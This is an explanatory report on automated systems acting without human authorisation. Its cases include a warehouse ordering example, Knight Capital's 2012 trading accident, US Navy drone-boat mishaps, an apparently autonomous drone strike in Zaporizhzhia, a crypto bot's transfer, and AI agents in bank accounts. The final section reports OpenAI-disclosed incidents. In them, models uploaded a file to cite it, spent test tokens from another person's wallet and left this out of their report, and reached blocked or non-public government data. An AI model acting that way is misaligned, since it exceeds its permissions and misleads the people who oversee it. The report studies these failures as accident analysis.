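# How automated systems in finance, logistics and defence act without human authorisation: failure modes and accident analysis

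## What it means for an automated system to act without authorisation

An automated system acts without authorisation when it does something that no accountable person has permitted it to do. The system may be a program that trades shares, one that orders goods for a warehouse, or an air-defence battery that fires on approaching aircraft. People automate such work because it is too fast for them, like reacting to a share price within a thousandth of a second, or too dull, like recounting a warehouse's stock every night. The owners give general permission once, and the system then takes thousands of specific actions under it. Some of those actions turn out to exceed that permission, and for others it is unclear whether they do.

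An automated system can act without authorisation with neither bad intentions nor sophisticated software. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can lose control through AI far less capable than any superintelligence, and that the potential for this has "existed for a long time".

### A program that buys paper

Suppose a warehouse uses a program to keep printer paper in stock. Every night the program reads the stock count. If the count is below 200 boxes, it sends the supplier an order for 500. The boxes arrive three days later, the count goes up, and the program reads the higher count that night. This is a control loop, a repeating cycle in which a system senses its surroundings, decides, acts and senses the result. Here, "decides" only means applying a rule to a number. Chin and colleagues call the three functions sensing, decision-making and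 intervention, and point out that sensing has to include what the last intervention changed.

The program has a flaw because it counts only the boxes in stock, and an order takes three days to arrive. On Monday night the count is 190, so the program orders 500 boxes. On Tuesday the count is 170 and nothing has arrived, so the program orders another 500, and on Wednesday, at 150, it does so again. By Thursday the warehouse has bought 1,500 boxes when 500 would have been enough. The count was accurate, the program followed its rule, and the supplier received every order. The programmer should have compared the 200-box threshold with the boxes in stock plus those already on their way.

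More ordinary faults can occur at any point in the cycle. The count may be a week old. The rule may keep triggering paper orders after the office has stopped printing, which Chin and colleagues call rigidity. Or the lorry may take a correct order to the wrong building.

### The parts of a permission

Authorisation is permission from an accountable person that sets what a system may do, how much, where and until when. Whether a system has exceeded its authority depends on the terms of that permission. For example, a purchasing program might place three orders of 500 boxes each, the second before the first has arrived. If the purchasing manager permitted orders of up to 500 boxes, all three were authorised. If she permitted at most 500 boxes on order at any one time, the second order was already a breach. She may well have intended to limit the total on order but entered a limit on each order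 instead.

Each part of the permission can fail separately. The person granting it may lack the authority, as when a developer with no power to spend the firm's money connects a test version to the live supplier account and sets off purchases. The action may differ from the one permitted. If the program was allowed to buy paper and an update lets it cancel other departments' orders to free up budget, those cancellations are unauthorised even if each one saves money. The amount is wrong if the program sends "500" and the supplier's software reads pallets instead of boxes. The place is wrong if somebody copies the settings file to a second warehouse and the program starts buying for a site the manager never mentioned. A permission meant for the start of the school year may also have no end date in the code, so the buying continues into winter. The 2012 accident at the trading firm Knight Capital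 involved a similar failure, in which code ran after it had outlived its purpose.

It can be hard to find out from outside an organisation who holds the authority. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to reconstruct how a typical AI company governs the coding agents it uses internally (programs in which a language model writes and runs software). They found nobody named as responsible for four control actions, including pausing or restricting a deployment, although the documents did name someone who could widen one. The researchers acknowledge that companies may have people in these roles without mentioning them. But if nobody is known to have the power to withdraw a permission, it is unclear when that permission ends.

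### In, on and out of the loop

A common shorthand describes a person as in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the paper-buying program drafts an order and waits for the manager to approve it. With a human on the loop, the program sends the order itself while she watches and can cancel. With a human out of the loop, the program sends the order and nobody can intervene. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) links "in the loop" roughly to the American military category of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and "on the loop" to operator-supervised weapons. The Pentagon defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...".

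These labels describe the arrangement between operator and machine, so the label for a given machine can change. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone that the American firm Anduril has marketed as having an operator on the loop, since it can fly the whole mission alone. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on every engagement, which puts a person in the loop. Outlook India notes that the terms are not universally agreed legal categories, and that the degree of control depends on the design, the deployment and whether an operator can intervene before the weapon strikes.

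People also use "in the loop" to mean different things. Some mean that a human starts the action, and others mean that a human approves an action a machine has proposed, which is a much smaller role. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, quotes American targeting doctrine as revised that April. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems "in which a human initiates actions", and it describes an expected move to systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring".

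*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" does active harm. The title is modelled on "greenwashing", because the phrase makes a system sound safe without saying what the human can do. Wilson and colleagues trace part of the confusion to two senses of "loop". A friend who keeps someone "in the loop" passes on information and normally expects no action. In an engineer's control loop, information flows in from the sensors and instructions flow back to the machinery. A supervisor who receives every alert but cannot change anything is in the loop only in the friend's sense. Firms may also benefit legally from this vagueness. European data-protection law, as Wilson and colleagues read it, grants certain rights only where a decision rests "solely on automated processing", so a firm that adds a nominal human may escape the corresponding duties.

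Their larger claim is that decision systems contain no loop, because the outcome does not flow back to the source of the information. That fits software that scores benefit claims better than it fits the systems discussed here. A trading program receives prices that its own orders have moved, and the paper-buying program receives data on its own deliveries. These systems do have a loop, so the labels are still useful as a first description. But the objection is a good reason to ask anyone who uses them what the person can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect. A manager who must approve 400 orders in ten minutes, from a screen without stock counts, is formally in the loop, but she would have approved all three of the week's paper orders.

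### Two tests for losing control

Chin and colleagues complain that writers on "loss of control" rarely define control. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and nobody controls whether they win a fair lottery. Control in this sense always belongs to a particular party and applies at a particular level. A delivery company can control its deliveries without steering its lorries, as long as the parcels keep arriving.

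This definition reflects why control matters, since a firm could have an off switch for every program it owns and still fail to keep paper in stock. But it is too broad for studying accidents. It would count a strike at the paper mill as a loss of some control, as well as a heating system that is too weak for a blizzard, even though the system did exactly what its owner set it to do.

Carlucci and colleagues use a narrower test. They note that other writers apply "loss of control" to anything from a temporary deviation to the permanent end of human oversight. For AI agents inside a company, they define it as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes those agents make in time to prevent serious harm. From here on, "loss of control" has this meaning, extended to automated systems of any kind. An investigator can check records to see whether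 there was a cap on orders, whether there was a log, whether someone could cancel, whether the off switch worked, and how long each took. "Serious harm" remains a matter of judgement, but the definition at least lets people identify that as the point on which they disagree.

The power to cancel an automated action gives a person control only if she can use it in time. If the supplier's lorry leaves at six and the manager arrives at nine, a working cancel button gives her no control over the night's orders. Using safety methods borrowed from other industries, Carlucci and colleagues found that one hazard is a stop command that arrives after the AI system has done the damage. They suggest this could happen because a warning sits in a queue, or because the responsible person sees the need to act but has to wait for the organisation's decision procedure.

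Not every system offers all four powers. Nobody can reverse an explosion, so human control over weapons depends almost entirely on the limits set beforehand and the chance to halt an attack under way.

Loss of control and lack of authorisation can each occur without the other. If the program orders 50,000 boxes that nobody authorised and the manager cancels the order in time, she has kept control throughout. A crew that deliberately fires a missile it cannot recall has authorised the strike but can no longer stop it.

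### Stray, excessive and uncomprehending

Sometimes an automated system does something that nobody ordered. For example, a forgotten test script might start up and send live purchases. The investigator has no instruction to compare the purchases with, so has to look for what triggered the script.

In other cases, somebody gave an order and the system exceeded its limits. Chin and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that offered customers discounts contrary to the airline's policy. Authorisation is harder to judge when the limits become unclear while the system is operating. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt them one by one, because the commander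 approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists. American policy does not clearly specify how tightly bounded such a target group must be.

A person can also formally approve an action without understanding it. For example, a manager sees "500" on her screen, takes it to mean boxes, and approves 500 pallets. The order was authorised, and she may still have to answer for it, since if misunderstanding cancelled an approval, anyone could disown a decision once it went wrong. But her approval explains almost nothing about how the pallets got there, because she did not know what limit she was setting.

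Malicious acts fall outside this category, even where their effects look the same. The American directive on autonomous weapons, in the 2012 version quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists enemy cyber attacks alongside human error, malfunctions and coding errors as causes of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. That grouping is sensible for an army that wants to prevent its weapons from misfiring for any reason. In accident analysis the difference matters, because the search for an explanation of an attack can stop when somebody finds the attacker's plan, and an accident has no plan behind it.

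A system acts with authorisation when someone has deliberately delegated the decision to it. If a manager knowingly lets a program choose a supplier and it picks one she dislikes, she has a reason to change the permission, but the program has not exceeded it.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

That last distinction is much harder to hold on to when people die than in the printer paper example. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with about five others. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* retells a New York Times account published on 24 August. Operators had launched the drones towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line, without designating a target there. The drone's software selected what to hit, most likely the propane tanks. The drone missed, struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded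 near people who were sheltering. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

Both armies already routinely use "last-mile autonomy", in which an operator picks a target and software keeps the drone locked on to it for the final seconds. In Zaporizhzhia, the drones reportedly had no person picking their targets. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's findings, the drones carried cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and none was transmitting. The small Nvidia computer on board was not encrypted, so the specialists could read the terrain images stored for navigation and the code for recognising targets.

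*Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, notes that the missing antennas alone would prove little, since a drone can also follow a preprogrammed route. The case for software targeting rests on the code and on Ukrainian accounts of it. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. Outlook India reports that Russia has not publicly confirmed any autonomous targeting. These findings make software targeting the most likely explanation, though much still depends on Ukrainian experts.

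If they are right, Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, was correct about the last choice when he said that "machines are making decisions to strike". But people chose the petrol station, trained the software on a class of objects, and launched a weapon that they could not call back. The published account does not describe the drone leaving its assigned area or attacking something it had not been trained to attack. As Just Security remarked about autonomous weapons in general, what makes a weapon autonomous is partly "the choice to let it do so". The miss is not evidence that the drone acted without authorisation, since a shell that a gunner aims by hand can also hit the wrong wall.

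The operators authorised the strike, although it resembles a loss of control because they could not halt it after launch. They had deliberately given up that power, and the limits they set beforehand directed an explosive at a petrol station in a city, so the order itself put civilians in danger. The authorisation leaves responsibility with the people who launched the attack, but it does not make the attack lawful.

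If the code had covered only military vehicles, or if the operators had believed that the drone would fly to fixed coordinates, the same three deaths would count as an accident. Nobody on the ground could have told the difference, because a drone that picks its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that follows an operator's choice. The investigators could look further only because someone had left the module unencrypted.

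## How leftover code and stray commands start actions nobody ordered

On the morning of 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital traded more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes. Customers had ordered only a tiny fraction of those shares, and nobody at the firm had ordered the rest. The extra trades came from software that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier but never deleted.

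The most detailed public account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of American stock markets, settled its case against Knight. The firm agreed to the settlement without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC wrote the order to show that Knight had broken a rule, so many of its pages cover paperwork that an engineer might have skipped, but it is very specific about the technical events.

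### A flag with two meanings

Knight took part in about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its main routes to the market was SMARS, a router that split each customer's order, called the "parent", into smaller "child" orders and sent them to whichever exchanges could fill them. For an order of 1,000 shares, the router might send a child order for 300, receive confirmation that it was filled, send another for 200, and continue until the total reached 1,000. To stop at the right total, it needed a running count of the shares filled.

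SMARS contained a function called Power Peg, which originally had a counter that made it stop sending child orders once they had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its live servers. In 2005 its programmers wanted the counter for another application, so they moved it to an earlier point in the SMARS code, which disabled the count inside Power Peg. Nobody retested Power Peg after the move, probably because nobody was using it.

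Most old code in firms' systems is harmless because nothing can start it, but Knight's Power Peg code would still run if an order arrived with a certain flag, a yes-or-no marker, set to "yes". In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, due to open on 1 August. Its programmers needed a flag for the orders that qualified, and they reused Power Peg's. The same update was supposed to delete Power Peg, so that "yes" would activate only the new code.

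That plan depended on every server getting the update. SMARS ran on eight servers, and Knight installed the new code on a few at a time from 27 July. A technician missed one server. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a review. As a result, "yes" would start the new programme on seven servers but would still start Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg could no longer count the shares it had traded.

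Installing the software in stages gave no protection here. It is normally a sensible precaution because a fault shows up on one or two machines before it reaches the rest. In this case the new code worked, and the server without it showed no fault until flagged orders started to arrive.

### The morning of 1 August

The first signs came at about 8:01, when an internal system at Knight began sending automatic e-mails about orders Knight had received for early trading under the new programme. The e-mails referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight's staff had received 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30.

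The SEC found that Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts and that staff "generally did not review them" on arrival, which is slightly more careful than the common description of them as unread. The early orders were also separate from the ones that later did the damage, although the missed server caused both problems. Even someone who opened an e-mail would have needed to remember a function that the firm had abandoned in 2003, and might have found the word "disabled" reassuring. Still, the messages identified the right program and function while there was time to act, and nobody used them to diagnose the problem before or after the market opened.

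When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. For each parent order it received, that server sent out child orders in rapid succession, regardless of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. The paper-buying program had the same flaw, since it did not count boxes already on their way, but it acted only once a night. Another part of Knight's order system had recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but it did not pass this on to SMARS.

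Senior staff could see large positions building up at the opening. While technicians looked for the cause, SMARS stayed connected to the market and kept trading. In one attempt at a repair, the technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This was a reasonable guess, because the trouble had started on the first morning Knight used the new software, and going back to the previous version is a standard remedy. But orders were still coming in with the flag set to "yes", which the previous version treated as an instruction to activate Power Peg, so Power Peg began running on those servers too.

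Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Eleven months later, its parent company merged with GETCO.

In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones. Many of Knight's orders were short sales, meaning it sold shares it did not own. American rules required Knight to mark these orders as short sales and to have reasonable grounds to believe it could borrow the shares. It did neither, because nobody had planned the sales.

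### The checks that were missing

In its announcement of the settlement, the SEC (2013) blamed two "critical technology missteps", the moved counter in 2005 and the botched installation in 2012. The accident also required a third, the reused flag. If the programmers had chosen a new flag, the eighth server would probably have mishandled the new orders less seriously, because nothing would have started Power Peg. If the counter had still worked, Power Peg would have filled 212 orders by an outdated method and then stopped.

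The SEC argued that Knight could have averted the accident with a simple double-check of the installation, a retest of Power Peg in 2005, or a procedure that fed the e-mails into the monitoring of its systems. These claims are plausible, but it is easy to name the right check once the fault is known, and each measure would have caught only a particular kind of mistake. The retest, for instance, would have required somebody to remember that moving a counter might affect code the firm no longer ran.

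Comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it would have been a much more general safeguard. In the 1,000-share example, a check between the router and the market would block any further orders once the router had bought 1,000 shares. This would work whether the excess came from Power Peg, a new bug or a typing error, even if the people who built the check did not know that Power Peg existed. Knight made no such comparison and had no procedure for halting SMARS when its output became abnormal.

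The firm had other pre-trade controls, automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches the market. Most of them checked orders before they reached SMARS, and they did not stop the 212 orders because those orders were valid. Another control limited each order's price to within 9.5% of the best price then quoted. It would not have stopped a large number of orders at ordinary prices, and Knight did not apply it to orders like these, which arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction.

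Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account in which the unwanted shares piled up, counting long and short positions together. By the end, those positions came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. The limit had no effect because Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly work out where the new ones were coming from. Their main monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, gave no automatic warnings and did not display the limits. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its reports that morning were inaccurate.

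Knight knew how to build an automatic cut-off but had not put one on the router. A footnote in the order mentions that one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

Knight had a warning of this kind of failure ten months earlier. In October 2011, it used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise. The following Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using the test data, and the desk's system generated real price quotes from it. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Afterwards, it restricted the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to its disaster recovery checklist.

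The SEC faulted Knight for fixing only the exact problem that had occurred, though those repairs were sensible and no firm can rebuild all its software after every loss. The test data and Power Peg were technically unrelated, but both times a system traded using data or code that should not have been in live use, and nothing downstream blocked the orders. If Knight had checked in 2011 what would stop each of its systems from sending mistaken orders, it would have found very little to stop SMARS.

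Knight's staff were also unlikely to raise that question in formal reviews. When the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the orders they send, took effect in 2011, the staff mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that these worked, which would not reveal any that were missing. They concluded that Knight complied, but the SEC disagreed and fined the firm $12 million in its first case under the rule.

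### A drone boat under tow

At Knight, a valid order started the wrong code. In a Californian harbour in June 2025, the mistake was in the command itself.

The US Navy was testing small uncrewed boats, and a support boat with a captain aboard was towing one of them out of the Channel Islands Harbor Marina. At about 3:28 p.m. on 23 June, the uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* gave this account and said a preliminary investigation indicated that the uncrewed boat had "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy held a safety stand-down, a pause in activity to deal with safety problems, and began introducing further precautions.

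The Navy would not say whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction. It also would not confirm the type of boat. DefenseScoop's sources had initially suggested it was a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot vessel made by BlackSea Technologies.

That August, four unnamed people familiar with the accident told Reuters that the boat was one of BlackSea's. A person with direct knowledge of the accident blamed a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The Navy and BlackSea declined to comment. On the same day, The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) stated that a human participant had sent the command, which was more than the Navy had said.

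That was right, if the journalist Katrina Manson's later account is correct. Her book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), describes the findings of a safety investigation. The test was part of Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of drones quickly, and was meant to try out autonomy software from L3Harris and Anduril on GARC boats. The crews were to tow the boats with their engines in neutral and enable the software only when well out to sea. Until then, a safety lock kept each boat from entering autonomy mode. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on one of the boats running the L3Harris software.

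Disabling a lock allows the mode to change but doesn't change it. Manson writes only that autonomy mode "had somehow turned on". The command that the Navy said started the engine may have been the same message from the dock or another one. L3Harris told Manson that the operator was not one of its employees.

In autonomy mode, the drone boat had to stay 80 metres away from every other object. It was tied to a towboat much closer than that, so it sped off, pulling the towboat with it. It repeatedly sped up and slowed down, swinging from side to side in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The captain had no way to take over the drone's controls. The drone then turned and sped back towards the overturned boat. The 80-metre rule does not explain why it came back, and Manson gives no reason. Another captain drove his boat between them, and the crew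 of a third boat pulled the man out. All this took about three minutes.

The software may have been following its rule correctly for at least the first part of the incident. Keeping 80 metres away from everything is cautious on the open sea but hazardous for a boat on a towline. Manson calls the operator's error a "classic" case of the fat finger, a slip at the controls, but that explains only how the sequence began. The system also allowed a single remote message to remove the lock from a boat while a person was a few metres away.

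After the investigation, engineers added a physical button to the drone boats to block such accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. The display would help a towboat captain see that a drone had become active, but the captain would still need a way to stop it.

Manson writes that, at the time of the accident, the people behind Replicator were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. The Navy has since become bolder. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) describes a GARC taking part in the sinking of a decommissioned assault ship off Hawaii on 17 July 2026. The same month, American forces sent three Corsairs, drone boats made by the rival firm Saronic, to strike a naval base in Iran. A stray command to an armed boat could cause far more harm than capsizing another boat.

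### The collision in July

A few weeks after the towing accident, two drone boats collided during another Navy test off California. The cause is less clear than the collision itself, which appears in videos obtained by Reuters. One boat lies still in the water, and another hits its starboard side, vaults over the deck and lands back in the sea. Reuters identified the boats as a Saronic and a BlackSea vessel, partly from the marking GARC-096. The Maritime Executive judged by eye that the drifting boat was a Corsair and the moving one a GARC, and noted that the GARC rode up on a wave just before the impact.

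Reuters reported that the first boat had stalled and officials were trying to fix a software fault when the second one struck it. The source who blamed the June accident on software failures and human error said the same of this one. Two other people said the Pentagon had since indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The pause suggests that officials had doubts about the software, but it does not show which program failed, or how.

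The collision is weaker evidence of this kind of failure than the towing accident is. One boat stopped when nobody wanted it to. The other may have been following orders and failed to avoid an obstacle, or it may have received a wrong command. The public evidence does not show which.

An uncommanded stop can also be dangerous. Designers often make a machine halt when it receives instructions it cannot use, because they assume that doing nothing is safe. In May 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running Anduril's software, and the boats rejected their inputs and idled. They became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews were still towing them ashore at nine the next morning. The Navy said the exercise was handled safely, but four sailors warned in a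 follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless somebody corrected the software configuration immediately.

Unreliable connections were another problem in that year's tests. *Starlink outage hitting US drone tests exposes Pentagon dependence on SpaceX*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, cites a Navy safety report on trials in April 2025, in which the Starlink satellite network had trouble carrying the data needed to control several vehicles at once. The safety report also found faults with the radios and a second network. Nothing published links these problems to the July collision, but they mean that an operator who noticed a boat behaving unexpectedly could not count on a command getting through.

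### Closing a path that nobody uses

Power Peg had served no purpose since 2003, but a "yes" on an order could still start it. The GARC's autonomy mode was meant only for use at sea, but a message from the dock could still allow the boat to enter that mode in the harbour. In both cases, people relied on nobody intending to use the function, even though the system would respond to the right signal regardless of intent.

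Both systems also had no working way to stop once they had started. Power Peg should have stopped when its counter reached the size of the customer's order, but the counter no longer worked. The boat could have stopped moving away once it was 80 metres clear, but a rope kept it from getting that far. This helps to explain why a slip that might have caused a single stray order led to 45 minutes of trading, and why one that might have caused a brief lurch capsized the boat.

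The Navy cannot solve its problem by deleting autonomy mode, because the boats are meant to run autonomously. It can only make the mode harder to enter by accident. A button that somebody has to press by hand does that better than another software setting that a remote message might change.

The accident on 1 August 2012 happened while Knight was trying to delete Power Peg, which it no longer needed. The firm would probably have avoided the accident if it had left Power Peg alone for a tenth year and given the new programme its own flag. Deleting the old code was still a good idea. Knight's mistake was to reuse Power Peg's flag for the new programme in the same update, before anyone had confirmed that the old code was gone from all eight servers.

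## How vague instructions let software agents exceed their authority

Power Peg and the drone boat's autonomy mode started at the wrong time, but programmers had written both functions in advance, so an engineer could have read the code and listed what each would do. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a series of actions through software tools. Its owner gives it an instruction in ordinary language, and the model chooses the actions as it runs, so nobody can list them beforehand.

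### From a sentence to a purchase

Suppose the warehouse replaces its paper-buying program with an agent. The manager writes, "Make sure we don't run out of paper before the exams, and keep the cost down." She gives the agent the supplier login, the company card and access to her email, because it might need any of them.

The agent first has to interpret her instruction, which doesn't say how much paper the exams will take or how much the agent may spend. A colleague who had worked there for a year would know that she meant a few hundred boxes. The agent has to infer the quantity from her emails and from patterns in its training data. It may find that the price per box falls by a third on an order of 5,000, and conclude that ordering that many is the way to keep the cost down.

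The agent then makes a tool call, a structured request that another program carries out. The request contains a product code, a card number and the quantity 5,000. The supplier's software accepts the order because the login is genuine and every field is valid. The manager can't cancel the order once the lorries have left.

With the old program, a programmer turned the manager's wishes into a rule once, and anyone could test that rule before using it. The agent interprets the manager's instruction again each time it runs, so the same wording may produce an order for 500 boxes one night and 5,000 the next.

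An order limit can be checked at several points. The manager can put one in the instruction, but the agent has to interpret that too. The agent can describe its plan and wait for her approval, which lets her catch a misreading if she looks closely, though people who get many such requests tend to approve them out of habit. A separate program can inspect the tool call and reject any quantity above 500. Because it checks only the quantity, it would block the order for 5,000 whether the agent misread the instruction, confused the units or reasoned badly about discounts. Knight lacked this kind of check between its router and the market. The supplier can also hold unusually large orders for a day to leave time to cancel.

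However, a check on the tool call covers only the tools the owner had in mind. It would not stop the agent from ordering from a different supplier through her e-mail account.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

According to ForkLog, OpenAI employee Nik Pash gave a cryptocurrency wallet to Lobstar Wilde, a trading bot he had built, on 20 February 2026. The bot's job was to turn $50,000 into $1 million, and its instructions included the words "make no mistakes". Two days later, a user of the social network X asked it for 4 SOL (about $310 in cryptocurrency), saying his uncle had tetanus. The bot sent him all its LOBSTAR tokens, about 5% of the total supply, then posted that it had tried to send "a beggar four dollars".

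The most likely explanation is that the bot sent 1,000 times the intended number of tokens by mistake. MEXC's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde may have "gifted" $250,000* (2026), a news item on a crypto exchange's website, gives the intended amount as 52,439 tokens and the amount sent as 52,439,000. It suggests that the bot misread data returned by another program, but describes this as speculation. Estimates of the value range from $250,000 to $441,000. The recipient got only about $40,000 for the tokens he sold, because there were too few buyers. The token's price then rose by nearly 190%, and MEXC's *5 Things We Know About the AI Bot* (2026) mentions that some users suspected a publicity stunt, so it is less certain that the transfer was an accident than that it happened.

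The consumer-finance site Finder, in an article carried by Boston 25 News, presents the case as an agent misreading a plain-language instruction. But if the error was in the number, the bot had understood the request well enough, and the fault lay in its permissions. Whatever limits Pash had set allowed it to give away everything in one transfer. The instruction "Make no mistakes" could not serve as a limit, because no software can test a transfer against it. Finder also argues that spending limits and manual approval would not have helped, partly because the transfer took seconds. However, a cap of, say, $500 per transfer applies before the money moves, however fast the transfer is.

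### Agents in bank accounts

The man who built the bot owned the wallet. With a bank account, both the customer and the bank can give or refuse permission, and reporting on agents in bank accounts has often confused the two.

On 22 October 2026 Axios reported that large American banks had detected outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts. Typically, a customer had asked an assistant for help and given it a username and password. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) gives the example of Muse, Meta's personal agent, which connects to a financial data service to analyse a user's spending. The customer permits this, but most banks require people to log in to their accounts themselves.

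Axios also described agents going beyond what customers had asked for. Its reporter Madison Mills told CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that unapproved actions included calling the bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder. She said the agents were not emptying accounts and were mostly following their users' instructions. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, similarly replied to the report that customers who share a password may break the bank's terms, but their agents are "in no way cyberattacks".

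The evidence that agents disobeyed customers is thin. It comes from unnamed sources at the banks, and IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that Reuters independently confirmed only that banks were blocking agents. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Charles Schwab, a broker, was blocking "tens and twenties" of attempts a week by the major agents, very few for a firm of its size. According to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, there was no confirmed report of a customer losing money.

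An agent can receive more permission than its task requires. A customer who wants advice on restaurant bills needs to share only a list of transactions, but the password that opens the list may also allow transfers. Banks have difficulty detecting when an agent uses this extra access. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* explains that software using the customer's phone, internet address and login looks to the bank like the customer. A senior bank official told Axios that banks also struggled to distinguish agents that customers had authorised from rogue ones.

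Several banks are therefore replacing shared passwords with connections that limit what an agent can do. Citigroup lets approved services read account information but does not let outside agents log in or make transactions. Schwab plans a connection through which an agent can check balances and do research but cannot move money. An agent that misunderstands a customer's instructions cannot make a payment under these limits, so the bank no longer needs to guess what the customer meant.

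It is unsettled who would pay if an agent transferred money by mistake. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* describes a refund as highly unlikely, because the law would treat a customer who shared a password as having acted voluntarily. IBTimes UK says responsibility depends on the circumstances, the law and the contract.

### The cases OpenAI disclosed

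OpenAI's records give a closer view of how agents exceed their authority, because the company could read what its models wrote while they worked. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June.

In one incident, a user asked an unreleased model for the names and ID numbers of lakes larger than 5 million square metres, with a citation to a web page. The model worked out the correct answer with a short program, so it had no web page to cite. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), it uploaded a file to the internet, without asking the user, so that it could cite the file. The citation looked like the evidence the user wanted, but it pointed to a file the model had supplied.

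In a more serious case on 26 June, testers asked a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family to update a prototype trading application and, if necessary, install supporting programs on a test version of the Ethereum network. Installation requires a small fee in test tokens, which have no real monetary value. The testers gave the model no funded wallet, and The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that the model had no permission to spend from any wallet it might find. The model first tried the usual free sources of test tokens. When those failed, it searched 362 addresses linked to publicly known recovery phrases, which work like master passwords, and paid from one that held enough.

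The model's written reasoning raised the question of permission and concluded that the payment was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens were worthless. OpenAI's report described the model as substituting "its own judgment about likely harm" for the account holder's permission. The final message to the testers left out the borrowed wallet, and OpenAI discovered the payment only in September.

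The testers had also told the model to restrict what the application's order button could do, and Qazinform's *OpenAI agent used someone else’s crypto wallet to deploy contracts* reports that the model did so. It therefore followed a limit on the product it was building but overstepped one on how it could pay for the work.

In two other cases, models doing research reached government data that was not open to them. One downloaded 24 years of hospital bed statistics from a government website that had at first blocked its request. The other, researching public spending on medicines during an internal test, gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the model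 had reached patient records. The breach happened in June, OpenAI noticed it in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September from an e-mail to a public mailbox.

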